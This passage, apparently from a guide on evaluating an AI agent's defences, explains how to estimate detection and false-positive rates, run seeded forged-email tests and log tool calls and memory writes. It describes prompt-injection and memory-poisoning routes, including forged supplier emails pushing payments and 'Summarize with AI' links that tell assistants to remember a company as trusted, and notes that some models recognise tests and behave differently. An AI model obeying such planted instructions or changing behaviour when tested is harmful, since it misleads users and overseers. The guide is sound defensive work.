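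The false-positive rate is the easiest of the four to estimate, because a company can review everything its screen flags. Suppose the screen lets 10,000 emails through and flags 108, and a reviewer finds that 8 of the flagged emails were attacks and 100 were harmless. The false-positive rate is about 1%, whether the 10,000 emails let through include no attacks or a hundred.

The detection rate depends almost entirely on those unseen attacks. To look for them, the company picks 300 of the passed emails at random, and the reviewer finds nothing wrong. If 100 attacks had got through, each would have had a 97% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance of missing all of them would be

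0.97^100 ≈ 0.048

or just under 5%. The audit therefore still permits about 100 misses at the usual level of confidence, and the detection rate could be as low as 8 / 108, or about 7%. It could also be 100%. To show that it is at least 80%, the company would have to rule out three or more misses, which would take a clean sample of about 6,300 emails.

A company can improve its audit by checking more of the riskiest items. If 200 of the passed emails mention bank details, the reviewer can check all 200. The reviewer has to ring the supplier as well as read the emails, because the merchant's forged email looks genuine. Otherwise the reviewer will count the attack as harmless, and the screen will look better than it is.

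Seeded test items give a more precise detection rate, at least for known kinds of attack. The company sends its own forged emails through the normal inbox and counts how many the screen flags. If it flags 80 of 100, the detection rate for emails of that kind is probably between 71% and 87%. The account named in the forged emails should belong to the company, so that a mistaken payment loses no money. The tester also has to delete the seeded items from the agent's memory afterwards and leave them out of the live statistics.

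The same seeded emails can test the gate and the guard if the tester follows them through to the payment. They should look like ordinary email because, as Rao and colleagues note, some models can recognise a test. Those models may then behave differently. Seeded emails can't test how the screen handles attacks the company hasn't thought of, so random audits are still worthwhile despite their low precision.

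### What companies have found in live use

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that businesses were using "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites to plant recommendations in AI assistants' memories. Clicking a button opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asks for a summary and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. In links from 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, and one was a security vendor.

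The report shows that people try to poison memories outside the laboratory, but it doesn't give any of the four rates. Microsoft doesn't say how many links its researchers examined, how many users clicked, or how many assistants stored the recommendation. It says only that the effect varied between assistants and over time. The 50 prompts may also be the ones that were easiest to find. Microsoft advises security teams to search for words such as "remember" and "trusted source", and if its own researchers searched in the same way, they would have missed prompts worded differently.

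The case also exposes a gap in the tests, because the planted instruction arrives as the user's own request. A screen that checks only tool outputs would never receive it, and a memory that accepts only the user's messages would store it. Testers would also have to decide whether a genuine company's advertisement counts as poison. It should if the user didn't knowingly ask the assistant to remember it.

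### What to log

None of the four rates can be calculated later if the agent's records are incomplete. *Input threats*, guidance from the software security non-profit OWASP, recommends logging each tool call with its arguments, its target and whether a person approved it. For each memory write, it recommends logging the source, the writer, the time and a summary or fingerprint of the content. It also recommends recording every decision to permit or deny an action, with the reason, in storage that the agent can't alter and that reveals any tampering.

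Microsoft's office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, already logs memory updates. In June 2026, Microsoft described the goal as tracing a memory from its source to its influence on later conversations. But a log of updates covers only what the assistant stored. To calculate a promotion-prevention rate, the operator also needs a record of the candidates that the gate refused.

| Rate | Records needed | Where the labels can come from |
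|---|---|---|
| Suspicious-ingestion detection rate | Every item screened, with its score | Seeded attacks; audits of passed items |
| False-positive rate | Flagged items and the total number screened | Review of flagged items |
| Blocked high-risk action rate | Every proposed high-risk call, allowed or blocked | Seeded attacks; review of blocked calls; checks of completed payments with the payee |
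| Promotion-prevention rate | Every candidate, with its source and the gate's decision | Seeded pairs of true and false claims; later corrections |

Some labels arrive weeks late, for example when the real merchant complains about an unpaid invoice, so the operator has to keep the logs at least that long. Rao and colleagues add that logs are often scattered across several systems, which makes it hard to connect a payment in April with an email in March unless both records share an identifier.

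OWASP also recommends logging changes to the model, its prompts and its safeguards, and adding newly discovered attacks to the tests. NIST has proposed sets of security controls for single agents and for groups of agents. A new model or threshold can change the measured rates, so the operator should rerun the seeded items after each such change and report the new results separately instead of averaging them with the old ones.
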